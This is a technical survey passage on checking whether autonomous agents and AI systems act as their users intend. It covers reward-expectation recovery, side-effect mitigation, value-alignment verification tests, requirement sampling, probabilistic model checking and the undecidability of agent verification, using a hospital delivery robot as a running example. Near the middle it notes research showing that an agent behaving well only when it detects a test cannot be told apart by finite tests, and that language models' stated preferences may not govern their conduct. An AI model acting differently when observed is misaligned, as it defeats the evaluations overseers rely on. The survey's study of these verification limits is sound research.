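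The example depends on the fact that the user can reward only the pressing of a switch. Rewards in this framework attach to actions, and the agent cannot act in either end state. If the user could reward arrival in the safe state, that reward would work in both models. Rewarding outcomes thus protects users from some mistakes about how an agent produces those outcomes, but it would not have helped the manager, who left out an outcome because she thought it was impossible.

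Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm recovers the expectations from the reward. It assumes that the user plans optimally in their own model, and that each expectation is either to visit a state or never to visit it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. In the user's model, list every state that no optimal policy visits. Any forbidden state must be on this list.
2. List every state that all optimal policies visit. Any goal must be on this second list.
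3. In the agent's model, look for a policy that avoids the whole first list and visits the whole second list.
4. If there is none, find a policy that breaks as few of these requirements as possible (strictly, one that minimises a total penalty for breaking them), and ask the user whether the states concerned really are forbidden or required.
5. Update the lists and try again until a policy works, the confirmed requirements prove impossible to meet together, or there is nothing left to ask.

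Each search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. In the manager's model, the best route uses the short corridor, so the isolation room and the long route go on the first list, and the corridor and the ward go on the second. The robot takes the corridor without asking if it is open, but has to ask if building work has closed it. The manager says that the robot need not use the corridor, may take the long route and must avoid the isolation room.

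As printed, the program requires each goal's frequency to be at least zero, which every policy satisfies, so a working version needs a small positive minimum. The search also does not use the reward, and designers would still have to pick the best of the policies that pass.

The tests used five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, in which the user's map differed slightly from the agent's. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of grid, and its slowest average time was under four minutes. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of the true one, took under a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It asked no questions, so the comparison mainly shows the value of asking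 them.

The new algorithm violated none of the user's expectations, but the test conditions guaranteed this. The algorithm had an exact copy of the user's model, and no people took part; a program answered every question correctly. In practice, the hard part is getting this model from a user, because the manager would have to mention that she thinks the door is locked before anyone knew it mattered. Designers who can get the model, perhaps by asking her to mark up a floor plan, can find the conflict before the robot moves.

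### Side effects outside the agent's model

The method also needs the agent's states to include whatever the user cares about. The robot can avoid the isolation room because the room is on its map, but if the map does not show rugs, expectations about rugs cannot affect its route.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, consider a household robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The designers could retrain the robot from feedback, but its state representation may lack the features needed to learn to avoid the rug, and they would have to test the changed model again. If rugs covered the whole floor, no policy could avoid them. So the paper proposes changing the room instead, for example by putting a protective sheet over the rug.

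The framework has two parties. The actor is the agent, which plans for its own task and knows nothing about side effects. The other party, usually the user, can alter the surroundings. The actor supplies sample trajectories of its best policy, and the user estimates the harm they would cause. If this exceeds the user's tolerance, the user picks the change $\omega$ with the highest utility:

$$U(\omega)=N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}-C(\omega)$$

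where $N$ is the penalty for side effects and $C$ the cost of the change. The actor then plans again, and the user rejects any change that delays the task by more than an agreed amount. In the paper's simulation, dirtying the rug costs 5, and a sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug and removal 0.4. For a rug of six squares that the robot would dirty once, the sheet has a utility of 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 and removal 2.6, so the user buys the sheet.

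A change that affects only features missing from the actor's model leaves its policy unchanged, so any earlier checks on the policy remain valid. Moving the rug off the robot's present route protects it only while the robot keeps to that route, whereas covering the rug protects it under every policy, including one the robot adopts later.

In the simulations, the user needed at most five sample trajectories to choose a change that prevented the avoidable side effects. Feedback on individual actions helped only if the robot generalised from it. Otherwise, the robot replaced each forbidden action with another that could be just as harmful.

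Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about household robots and self-driving cars, and analysed 180 valid responses for each:

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate a mild side effect | 77% (water sprayed on a wall) | 88% (a bumpy ride over potholes) |
| Would help to prevent side effects | 74% (fit a protective sheet) | 92.5% (fit a pothole sensor) |
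| Of those, would pay for it | 64% ($10) | 62% ($50) |

Only 57% would tolerate a car that braked hard at stop signs. The last two rows together imply that about 48% of all respondents would buy the sheet and 57% the sensor. The products were hypothetical, so actual sales might be lower. The sensor also changes the car rather than its surroundings. Like a surrogate feature, it gives the car something new to perceive, so the 92.5% is weak evidence that people would alter their surroundings to suit a machine.

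Designers can use this method before deployment if they have a map of the place and can compute the agent's policy. It requires more work from the user than the other checks do, because the user has to study the trajectories, assign each side effect a penalty in the same units as the cost of preventing it, and list the changes they would accept. The method assumes that side effects are undesirable but not dangerous, and it finds only those that the user can recognise from a trajectory. A homeowner could see from a route drawn on a floor plan that the box crosses the rug, but a nurse could not learn from such a drawing that the robot's motor wakes the patients.

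## Can a few questions show that an agent will choose as its user would?

A hospital that buys a robot from another firm may never see the robot's reward function, but its staff might still be able to question the robot. This approach starts from *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which studies how short such a test can be and compares it to a driving test. A tester prepares one set of questions from the user's values and gives it to every robot. The result is only a pass or a fail, so the test can be much shorter than an attempt to learn everything about a robot's reward function.

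### What a pass should mean

Brown and colleagues assume that the user has a reward function $R$ of their own, which plays the part of user utility. Write $V_R^*(s)$ for the best value achievable from state $s$ by the user's reward, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ for the value of the robot's policy $\pi'$ by the same reward. The policy is $\epsilon$-aligned if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

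Alignment is exact when $\epsilon=0$. Because the bound applies in every state, good choices at a busy junction cannot make up for a bad one at a junction the robot rarely reaches.

The tester then looks for the smallest set of questions $T$ that satisfies two limits:

$$\Pr[\text{a misaligned robot passes } T]\le\delta_{\text{fpr}}\qquad \Pr[\text{an aligned robot fails } T]\le\delta_{\text{fnr}}$$

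A hospital would probably want the first limit to be much stricter than the second, since wrongly rejecting a good robot only means looking for another.

### Different rewards, same choices

In the original two-route example, every $w$ above 60 favours the long route, so the robot's reward does not have to equal the user's. Finding a difference between the two rewards would therefore not show that the robot is misaligned.

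A robot may not choose as its user would even if the user's best policy is optimal under the robot's reward, because other policies may be optimal too. Brown and colleagues call the set of reward functions under which a policy is optimal the policy's consistent reward set. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal and the robot might do anything. A robot with $w = 60$ has the same problem on a smaller scale, because both routes are optimal for it.

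The test therefore needs a stricter condition. Every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward $R'$ must also be optimal under the user's:

$$\text{OPT}(R')\subseteq\text{OPT}(R)$$

The reward functions that satisfy this condition form the aligned reward set.

To turn the condition into something a tester can check, Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, such as minutes and startled patients. Let $\theta$ be the list of the robot's weights. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the user's best policy afterwards. The robot's reward function is in the aligned set if

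$$\theta\cdot[\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)]>0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that is best for the user there, and every action $b$ that is not. If these inequalities hold, no departure from the user's best policy would earn the robot more, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Since each wrong action is strictly worse, none of the robot's optimal policies can include one. The all-zero reward fails because it makes the left side 0.

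The tester computes the $\Phi$ terms once, from the user's reward, and never has to work out a robot's best policy. Many of the inequalities usually follow from others, and a linear program finds the ones the tester can drop.

A perfectly aligned robot can also fail the condition. Suppose the user likes two lifts equally and prefers both to the ramp, while the robot ranks the first lift above the ramp and the ramp above the second lift. The robot will always take the first lift, which suits the user, but its ranking violates the inequality that puts the second lift above the ramp. This can happen only when the user has more than one best action.

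### The two-junction test

Suppose the hospital robot loses $u$ for each minute and $v$ for each startled patient, and the tester knows neither number. At the first junction, the short route saves 3 minutes at a 0.05 chance of startling someone. A robot that prefers the long route there must satisfy

$$0.05\,v>3u$$

At a second junction, the short route also saves 3 minutes, but the chance of startling someone is only 0.01. A robot that prefers the short route there must satisfy

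$$3u>0.01\,v$$

A ward with $w = 100$ would give both of these answers. Together, the answers show that $u$ and $v$ are both positive, so the robot counts both delay and fright as bad. The answers also show that the robot's value of $w$, which is $v/u$, is above 60 and below 300.

The two answers certify any robot that maximises a reward of this form, whatever its exact weights, but only at some junctions. If a short route saves $m$ minutes at a chance $p$ of startling someone, the choice changes at $w=m/p$. All robots that pass will choose as the ward would if $m/p$ is at most 60 or at least 300.

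| Minutes saved | Chance of startling | Break-even $w$ | Ward's choice ($w=100$) | Robots that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 60 | long | all long |
| 2 | 0.04 | 50 | long | all long |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | short | all short |
| 3 | 0.005 | 600 | short | all short |
| 4 | 0.05 | 80 | long | some short, some long |
| 3 | 0.02 | 150 | short | some short, some long |

At the last of these junctions, a robot with $w = 200$ would take the long route. The short route would have saved 3 minutes, with an expected loss equivalent to 2 minutes, so the robot's choice leaves the ward worse off by the equivalent of one minute. In general, a wrong choice by a robot that has passed sets this ward back by the equivalent of less than $200p$ minutes, or under 4 minutes where $p$ is 0.02. A hospital that could accept that loss would not need to ask another question.

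To test for exact alignment, the hospital should ask about the two junctions whose break-even figures are closest to 100, one above and one below. Those two questions would be enough even if the building had a thousand junctions, because a robot that answered them correctly would be right about all the others. The length of the test depends much more on the number of features in the reward than on the size of the building.

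### What the tester can ask

Brown and colleagues prove that four kinds of query allow exact verification of a rational robot, meaning one that always takes an action with the highest value under its own reward. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

| What the robot reports | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
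| Its reward in chosen states | at most $k$ |
| The values it assigns to states and actions | at most $k(d+1)$ |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | grows only logarithmically with random comparisons |

With the second and third kinds, the tester can solve for the weights and then check whether they satisfy the inequalities. The tester cannot solve for the weights from preferences, but each preference gives an inequality, as the answers about the two junctions did. Verification is exact once the preferences together imply all the inequalities that define alignment. Preferences are the kind a buyer is most likely to be able to ask for, while designers who wrote the reward function can read the weights directly.

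Watching what the robot does gives weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the policy, because the robot may be choosing at random. A robot that takes the right route 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake. A robot with the all-zero reward that decides by coin toss would pass the two-junction test one time in four if the tester recorded only its routes. It would fail if the tester asked for its preferences and allowed the answer "neither".

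This result does not apply to designers who can read the complete policy. They can compare the probability of each action in every state with the user's best actions.

### Gridworlds and a driving simulator

A buyer who can observe only the robot's actions can test it only imperfectly. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states in which to observe it. The first picks critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action. The second uses an algorithm designed for teaching to find a few routes that reveal as much as possible about the reward. The third uses the states that produce the inequalities left after the tester removes the redundant ones.

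They compared these methods with the exact tests in gridworlds, maps of squares where an agent moves up, down, left or right. For each map size and number of features, they generated 50 maps with random rewards and sampled 50 other reward functions to create agents to test. Reading the weights and asking for preferences both gave perfect accuracy. The teaching method was nearly perfect, and the third method needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. The critical-state test needed more questions on larger maps even when the reward was no more complicated, because it included many states that mattered for the same reason. The reported accuracy covers only misaligned agents, so it reflects how often the tests wrongly passed an agent but not how often they wrongly failed one.

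In one illustration, an agent on an island gets 50 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 on each ordinary square and loses 50 on each water square. Two preferences are enough to verify any rational agent that shares these features. It must prefer reaching the goal to wandering about, and walking on land to entering the water.

The driving experiment dropped the assumption that the user can write down a reward function. A program showed a simulated user pairs of car trajectories and recorded which one the user preferred in each pair. It then estimated the user's weights and built a test from the recorded questions. It discarded any question whose two trajectories differed in estimated value by less than $\epsilon$, because a good enough robot might answer it differently from the user. It also discarded redundant questions.

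The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the user had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers from the user brought little improvement. Brown and colleagues counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the user's on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the experiment shows that a short questionnaire can predict the result of a long one. They did not measure how much value a car using each reward function would lose on the road.

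A pilot study gives weak evidence that the method works for people. The researchers supplied their own preferences, and accuracy reached 72% at the best setting of $\epsilon$. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They labeled a reward function as aligned if a trajectory it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a reward that gives a reasonable drive from one starting point may fail elsewhere.

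### Two environments for an infinite family

A robot that passes its test in one hospital may have to work in another. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two to establish $\epsilon$-alignment across an infinite family of environments. These environments share the same states and user reward, but may differ in actions, transition probabilities and starting points. The proof does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

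In each state of both environments, the robot can either stay forever or gamble, which takes it to the user's favourite state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the user's least favourite. Suppose the user's rewards for those two states are 1 and 0, and the reward for a blocked corridor is 0.6. The tester sets $\alpha$ for the corridor at 0.55 in the first environment, where the robot should stay, and at 0.65 in the second, where it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the blocked corridor between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale. The tester chooses $\alpha$ for the other states in the same way.

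If the robot's reward is never wrong by more than $\eta$, the value it assigns to any policy is wrong by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the worst case, it overrates its own policy by that much and underrates the user's best policy by the same amount, so the user loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 1, out of a best possible total of 10.

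Each of the theorem's "two queries" is a request for a complete policy. With 100 states, that means 196 separate choices, two for every state except the best and the worst. The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary across the family, but the same tolerance $\eta$ permits a loss of 10 when $\gamma=0.99$, so the tester has to set it for the highest discount factor the robot will face. The all-zero reward is a problem here too, because the proof divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, which is zero in this case. A robot that was indifferent to everything could also make all the right choices by luck.

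Nobody could build a real ward in which one action produces calm with probability 0.55 and chaos otherwise. So the tester would have to simulate the ward or describe it to the robot, and then trust that the robot would choose the same way in a real one.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

The two-junction test assumed that the robot's reward depends only on minutes and startled patients. A robot whose reward ignores patients but deducts 1 for each minute and 4 for each door would also give the correct answer at both junctions if the short route had a door at the first and none at the second. It would then startle patients wherever a short route has no door.

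Brown and colleagues consider shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that the features can be as complex as a neural network can learn, and that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a person does. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the related problem of people forgetting to convey something that matters. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass at varying distances from a laptop. The demonstrations don't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to think about it. The method identifies features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, reports to the person which ones are uncertain, and requests more demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, it recovered people's rewards better than random questions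 did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose preference questions. Both methods still need a list of candidate features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them, so neither would identify the doors as relevant unless doors were on the list.

The test also relies on the robot acting on its reward. The office robot that planned only two steps ahead would rank complete histories correctly but choose the wrong errand. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure a similar gap in large language models. They define a model's rational value risk as the expected utility of ideal answers minus that of the answers it gives. In one comparison, where 0.5 means as good as an answer that people had preferred, a Llama model rated its own answers at 0.524 and a much stronger model's at 0.643. Qian and He found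 such gaps in every model they tested, and training in human values reduced but didn't remove them. But their measure doesn't separate irrationality from lack of ability, since the Llama model may not have been able to write the better answers.

### Answers and conduct

A robot could also report preferences that do not govern its actions. For a conventional decision-theoretic agent, designers can rule this out by checking that the routines for answering questions and selecting actions use the same reward function. Language models have no such function to inspect.

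Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions where winning would fund some outcome. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result in 76.8% of cases.

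This is good evidence that consistent answers do not guarantee matching behaviour elsewhere. It is less direct evidence against preference tests, because the models could not choose between outcomes while writing. A model might put the same effort into every essay and still pick its preferred outcome when given a choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing choices with consequences, since it required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose.

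A model's answers may also be less consistent than a utility function implies. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared graded versions of the same statement with a fixed set of other statements. A coherent model should favour each version more often as the grade rises, but the paper found current models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. If a model's answers do not come from a single reward function, a few of them cannot establish what the rest will be.

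An agent is even harder to test if it can recognise a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned agent from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

### Users who are unsure of their own values

An agent that answers honestly can still fail a test if the tester is wrong about what the user would choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent shown a person's choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent shown the instructions. An agent shown as few as two choices predicted as well as one shown the instructions.

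This supports building a test from a user's choices, as Brown and colleagues did for driving. But more than a quarter of the predictions were wrong, and people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility were harder to predict. People commonly prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, for example, but switch to the gamble when the chance of winning each prize shrinks by the same factor. No reward function ranks gambles that way. A robot that disagreed with such a person on one question might be making the choice that person would make on the next.

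Users may also be reliable in most situations and mistaken in a few. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that a learner can overcome the limits this places on learning from feedback if it can direct its questions to the situations where the feedback is wrong. For a ward, that might mean asking several nurses about night deliveries if their answers about nights tend to conflict.

Having a language model answer on the user's behalf would save time but could make the answer key worse. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for the other. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers, so a test written from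 those answers might be impossible for any rational robot to get entirely right.

### Testing without a reward function

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, avoid most of these assumptions by testing what a system does against many separate requirements. Each requirement has a measure of loss, a set of situations and a limit on the average loss. For the hospital robot, one requirement might be that it startles someone on at most 3% of night runs. This approach does not require the robot to be rational or its users to have a single reward function.

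The tester draws requirements at random from the collection, runs the robot several times on each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the limit on every requirement drawn. Suppose the tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a robot whose average loss is over the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula calls for 120 requirements with 35 runs on each, or 4,200 runs. The two-junction test needed only two answers, largely because it assumed a rational robot with known features.

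For rare harms, 4,200 runs are not enough. With a margin of 0.1, the test is not guaranteed to catch a robot that startles someone on 12% of night runs, four times the limit. With only 35 runs per requirement, a good robot could also fail by chance. One that startles someone on 2% of runs would exceed a 3% limit about 15% of the time, so if all 120 requirements were like this, it would almost certainly fail at least one. Reducing the margin to 0.01 solves both problems but raises the total to 415,920 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a ward.

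The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements the tester draws from, and it allows up to 5% of them to fail badly. Those could include the one patients care about most, so the hospital should separately test any requirement it considers essential, or try to prove that the robot's policy meets it. If the designers change the robot after a failure, the tester has to draw fresh requirements and run the test again.

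## What can proof and simulation show about an agent before it runs?

A hospital might insist that its robot have at most a 5% chance of startling anyone in ten deliveries. Designers who have a model of the ward and a finished policy can calculate that chance exactly, without running the robot. If the model is too large for that, they can run the policy many times in a simulator and estimate the chance by counting failures. Both results apply to the model, which may differ from the real ward.

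### Calculating the chance of an event

As in the calculation of gradients, fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

The designers label the states that matter to them, such as "startled" for any state in which the robot has startled a patient. They then give the labelled chain to a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in such a chain. Many model checkers accept questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the hospital's requirement is

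$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F^{\le 10}\ \text{startled}\,]$$

Here $F^{\le 10}$ means "at some point within ten steps", and one step is one delivery. Write $q_k(s)$ for the chance of reaching a "startled" state within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ already has the label. Otherwise it is 0 when $k=0$, and for larger $k$ it satisfies

$$q_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,q_{k-1}(s')$$

The checker works up from $k=0$ to $k=10$, much as value iteration does but with no choice of action to make.

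Suppose each delivery has a 0.004 chance of startling a patient. The chance of this happening at least once in ten deliveries is $1-0.996^{10}=0.039$, so the robot meets the limit of 0.05. This is a proof because the calculation covers every possible sequence of ten deliveries. But if the true chance per delivery is 0.01, the figure for ten deliveries is 0.096 and the robot breaks the limit. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes a chance of 0.004.

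The limit holds only if the true chance is at most 0.0051. To establish that with 95% confidence, the designers could run a trial of 585 deliveries and require that the robot startle nobody. A robot with a true chance of 0.004 would pass this trial only about one time in ten, so in practice they would need a longer trial that allowed for a few failures. Measuring the chance could therefore take weeks, even though the calculation that depends on it takes only a moment.

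Designers who have not settled on a policy can give the checker the MDP and ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce. If the robot can also travel slowly, with a 0.002 chance of startling someone per delivery, the probability for ten deliveries lies between 0.020 and 0.039. The highest figure is below the limit of 0.05, so the robot meets the limit with any mixture of the two speeds, including one it learns later.

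### Agents built to be checked

Many autonomous systems choose their actions with a program rather than a table. A common design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which keeps a set of beliefs, selects plans from a library when those beliefs change, and carries out the plans step by step. Programmers write the plans, and the agent usually doesn't calculate expected utilities. To check such an agent with the methods above, someone has to turn its program into a Markov chain or an MDP.

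*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) presents the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), a design meant to make verification easier. Jason, an existing BDI language, handles one event and performs one action in each reasoning cycle, so a model of a Jason agent must keep track of the events and actions still waiting. LISA handles all current events at once and runs its plans in parallel. The only choice left open is which plan to use when one event triggers several.

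*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) proves that a LISA agent is always a Markov decision process, and that it is a Markov chain if all its plans have different triggering conditions. Each state records the agent's beliefs, the latest changes to them, and the step that each plan has reached. The designer adds probabilities to the agent's program for what it may perceive and for the possible results of its actions. A script then takes a fraction of a second to translate the whole program into a model for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker.

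One example is a boat that searches for sea mines. It has ten plans, and it stops for instructions if the sea becomes too rough. The Markov chain version of the model has 157,072 states. The model checker PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and two more to find that the boat has a 0.6389 chance of completing its mission within 100 steps. In the Markov decision process version, which has 270,268 states, the boat can either go back at once for spots it has missed or return to them at the end. However it chooses, its chance of success is at least 0.6357. If a navy required a 90% chance of success, it would know before launch that it had to change something.

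These results depend on figures the designer entered, such as a 0.6 chance that the human operator tells a waiting boat to continue. Izzo and colleagues do not compare the model with a real boat, so the example demonstrates the translation and the speed of the check, but not that the 0.64 is accurate.

A proof that something is impossible can survive errors in a model's probabilities that would invalidate a proof that it is improbable. For example, a designer can use PRISM to compute the highest probability that the agent will ever execute "go left" and "go right" at the same time. A result of zero depends only on which transitions the model allows, not on how likely they are. Lowering the operator's 0.6 to 0.3 would not affect it, but adding a transition that the designer had forgotten might.

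Independence is another assumption to check. The simplest theorem in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* requires the agent's sensor readings and the results of its actions to be probabilistically independent, just as the hospital calculation treated the ten deliveries as independent. If building work raises the chance of startling someone to 0.04 on one day in ten, and the chance is zero on all other days, the average is still 0.004. For ten deliveries on the same day, the chance of startling at least one person falls from 0.039 to 0.034, but the chance of startling people on two or more deliveries rises from 0.0007 to 0.0058, about eight times as high. For a ward where repeated frights are a particular concern, relying on the model that assumes independence would be a mistake. Izzo and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem without independence,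 but it requires the designers to model the surroundings and the human operator as further Markov chains that can affect each other.

They suggest that an agent could also query its PRISM model while it is running and choose the plan most likely to succeed. Such an agent would be decision-theoretic, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Proving that an agent acts on its beliefs

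Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, leave probabilities out and prove something about the agent's choices alone. They argue that the most important thing to establish is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In symbols, they replace the first of these properties with the second:

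$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\Box\,B_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The box means "at every future moment" and $B_{\text{agent}}$ means "the agent believes that". The first property is that nothing bad ever happens, and the second is that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening.

A detailed model of the surroundings contains assumptions that its users, and sometimes its builders, may not notice. To avoid these assumptions, the checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), supplies the agent with every possible combination of perceptions, whether or not the real world could produce them. AJPF runs the agent's actual program through all its possible executions, so no one has to translate the program into a separate model.

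In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped after an earthquake. The checker proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Neither result guarantees that the robot finds anybody. To prove that it finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the motors take the robot where it believes it is going, and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might keep missing each other.

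The method also lets designers check agents one at a time. A second robot, the lifter, clears rubble when the first, the searcher, reports a person. The team proved separately that the searcher sends a message after finding someone and that the lifter, on receiving the message, eventually believes it has freed them. They then assumed that messages arrive and derived that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter eventually believes it has freed them. This avoided checking every combination of the two robots' states. They applied the same approach to satellites and adaptive cruise control.

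The hospital robot holds probabilities rather than yes-or-no beliefs, so its designers would have to choose a threshold. After a clear reading from the corridor sensor described earlier, the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to meeting a patient, and after a busy reading it assigns 0.6. The designers could set the threshold at 0.3 and prove that the robot never enters the corridor when the probability is above it.

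This would still be true of the robot beside the linen cupboard. The sensor always reads clear there, so the robot puts the probability of meeting a patient at 0.1, enters, and meets one half the time. A probabilistic model checker could reveal the problem only if the designers had included the cupboard and the true probability of 0.5 in their model. PRISM also checks a translation of the program, and either version might contain errors that the other does not. A belief-based proof avoids that risk by checking the program itself, but it doesn't show how often the agent's beliefs are wrong or its actions fail.

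Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, thinks the belief-based approach leaves out the hard part. Jilk imagines an agent with a component that can output only "good action" or "bad action". Its developers could easily prove that the component always outputs "good action", but the rest of the program would determine what the agent did. Jilk accepts that an earlier version of the approach was not as empty as this example. Such proofs can also be useful in narrow, regulated settings, Jilk grants, but they cover the agent's intentions rather than the outcomes people care about.

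The objection is right about what the proof covers, and Dennis and colleagues state the same limit. It is less persuasive as a reason to skip the proof, because once the designers know the robot acts correctly on its beliefs, they can concentrate on measuring how often a clear reading is wrong in each place the robot might stand.

Designers can also combine the two methods. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes earlier work that translated agents from AJPF into PRISM's language. PRISM was much faster than AJPF and could check a wider range of properties, although the largest case in that comparison had only 408 states. AJPF is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because it checks the code that will run in operation. The paper adds that designers could translate the properties they have proved into everyday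 language, so that stakeholders without formal training can judge whether these match what they asked for. This would help with validation, since a proof is of little use to the ward if it covers the wrong property.

### Checking plans before there is any code

The checks described so far need a model or a working program. In *Early Detection of Design Faults Relative to Requirement Specifications in Agent-Based Models*, Abushark, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) check a BDI agent when it exists only as design diagrams. One diagram lists the steps of a typical scenario, another breaks the goals into subgoals, and a third shows what triggers each of the agent's plans and what each plan does.

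Their tool turns the scenario into a Petri net, a network in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. It then extracts every sequence of steps the plans could produce and tries to run each one through the network. If a sequence gets stuck, stops too soon or has steps left over, the tool reports a possible defect. In a system for organising academic conferences, the team planted four defects, including a missing step for assigning reviewers to papers. The tool examined 12,951 sequences and found all four.

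The tool did less well on defects planted by two experienced designers from outside the team. They made 11 altered versions of the same design, eight of them defective. The tool caught four of the eight and raised no false alarms about the three sound versions. The four it missed were all additions to the design, which the tool ignores because extra steps might belong to a different scenario. For the same reason, it could pass a hospital robot that photographed every patient while handing over the medicine, even though the ward might find that more objectionable than a missing step.

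The number of sequences also grows exponentially. A design with 33 plans had 6.8 million sequences and took 38 seconds. One with 61 plans had 5.2 billion and took 17 hours.

In *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning*, Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina avoid listing the sequences by giving the design and the scenario to an automated planner, which searches for a run of the plans that contains the required steps in the right order. If there is none, the planner may skip a step or swap two neighbouring ones. Each such change carries a penalty of 100, compared with 1 for an ordinary move, so the planner makes as few changes as it can. Its solution shows the designer where the plans and the scenario disagree. In a bookshop example, the requirements include checking the stock before taking payment, but the selling agent's plans omit the stock check.

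This method can handle designs with loops, and on 16,088 randomly generated cases it finished within ten minutes more often than two model checkers did. In one group of medium-sized designs, it averaged 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.3 and 22 for the model checkers. But Yadav and colleagues test only whether at least one run fits the scenario, which is easier than testing whether every run does, as Abushark and colleagues do. If a robot had two plans for handing over medicine and only one included a check of the patient's name, the design would pass the easier test.

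Neither check involves probabilities or utilities, but both are useful for a decision-theoretic agent whose program limits what it may do, as the driving program in Icarus did. They can show early that the program leaves no way to perform a required step.

### Why no checker works for every agent

Jilk proves that no procedure could check all possible agents against a standard of behaviour. Jilk treats an agent as a program that takes the complete history of its perceptions and actions and produces the next action. A standard is a set of acceptable histories, which must exclude at least one history and always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. An agent meets the standard if, after every acceptable history, it chooses an action that keeps the history acceptable whatever the agent perceives next.

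Under these conditions, some programs meet the standard and others do not. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written. By the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. So no algorithm can correctly decide for every agent whether it meets the standard.

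For example, a delivery robot might perform one more step of a long calculation after each delivery, and ram the nearest trolley if the calculation ever finishes. To certify this robot, a checker would have to determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

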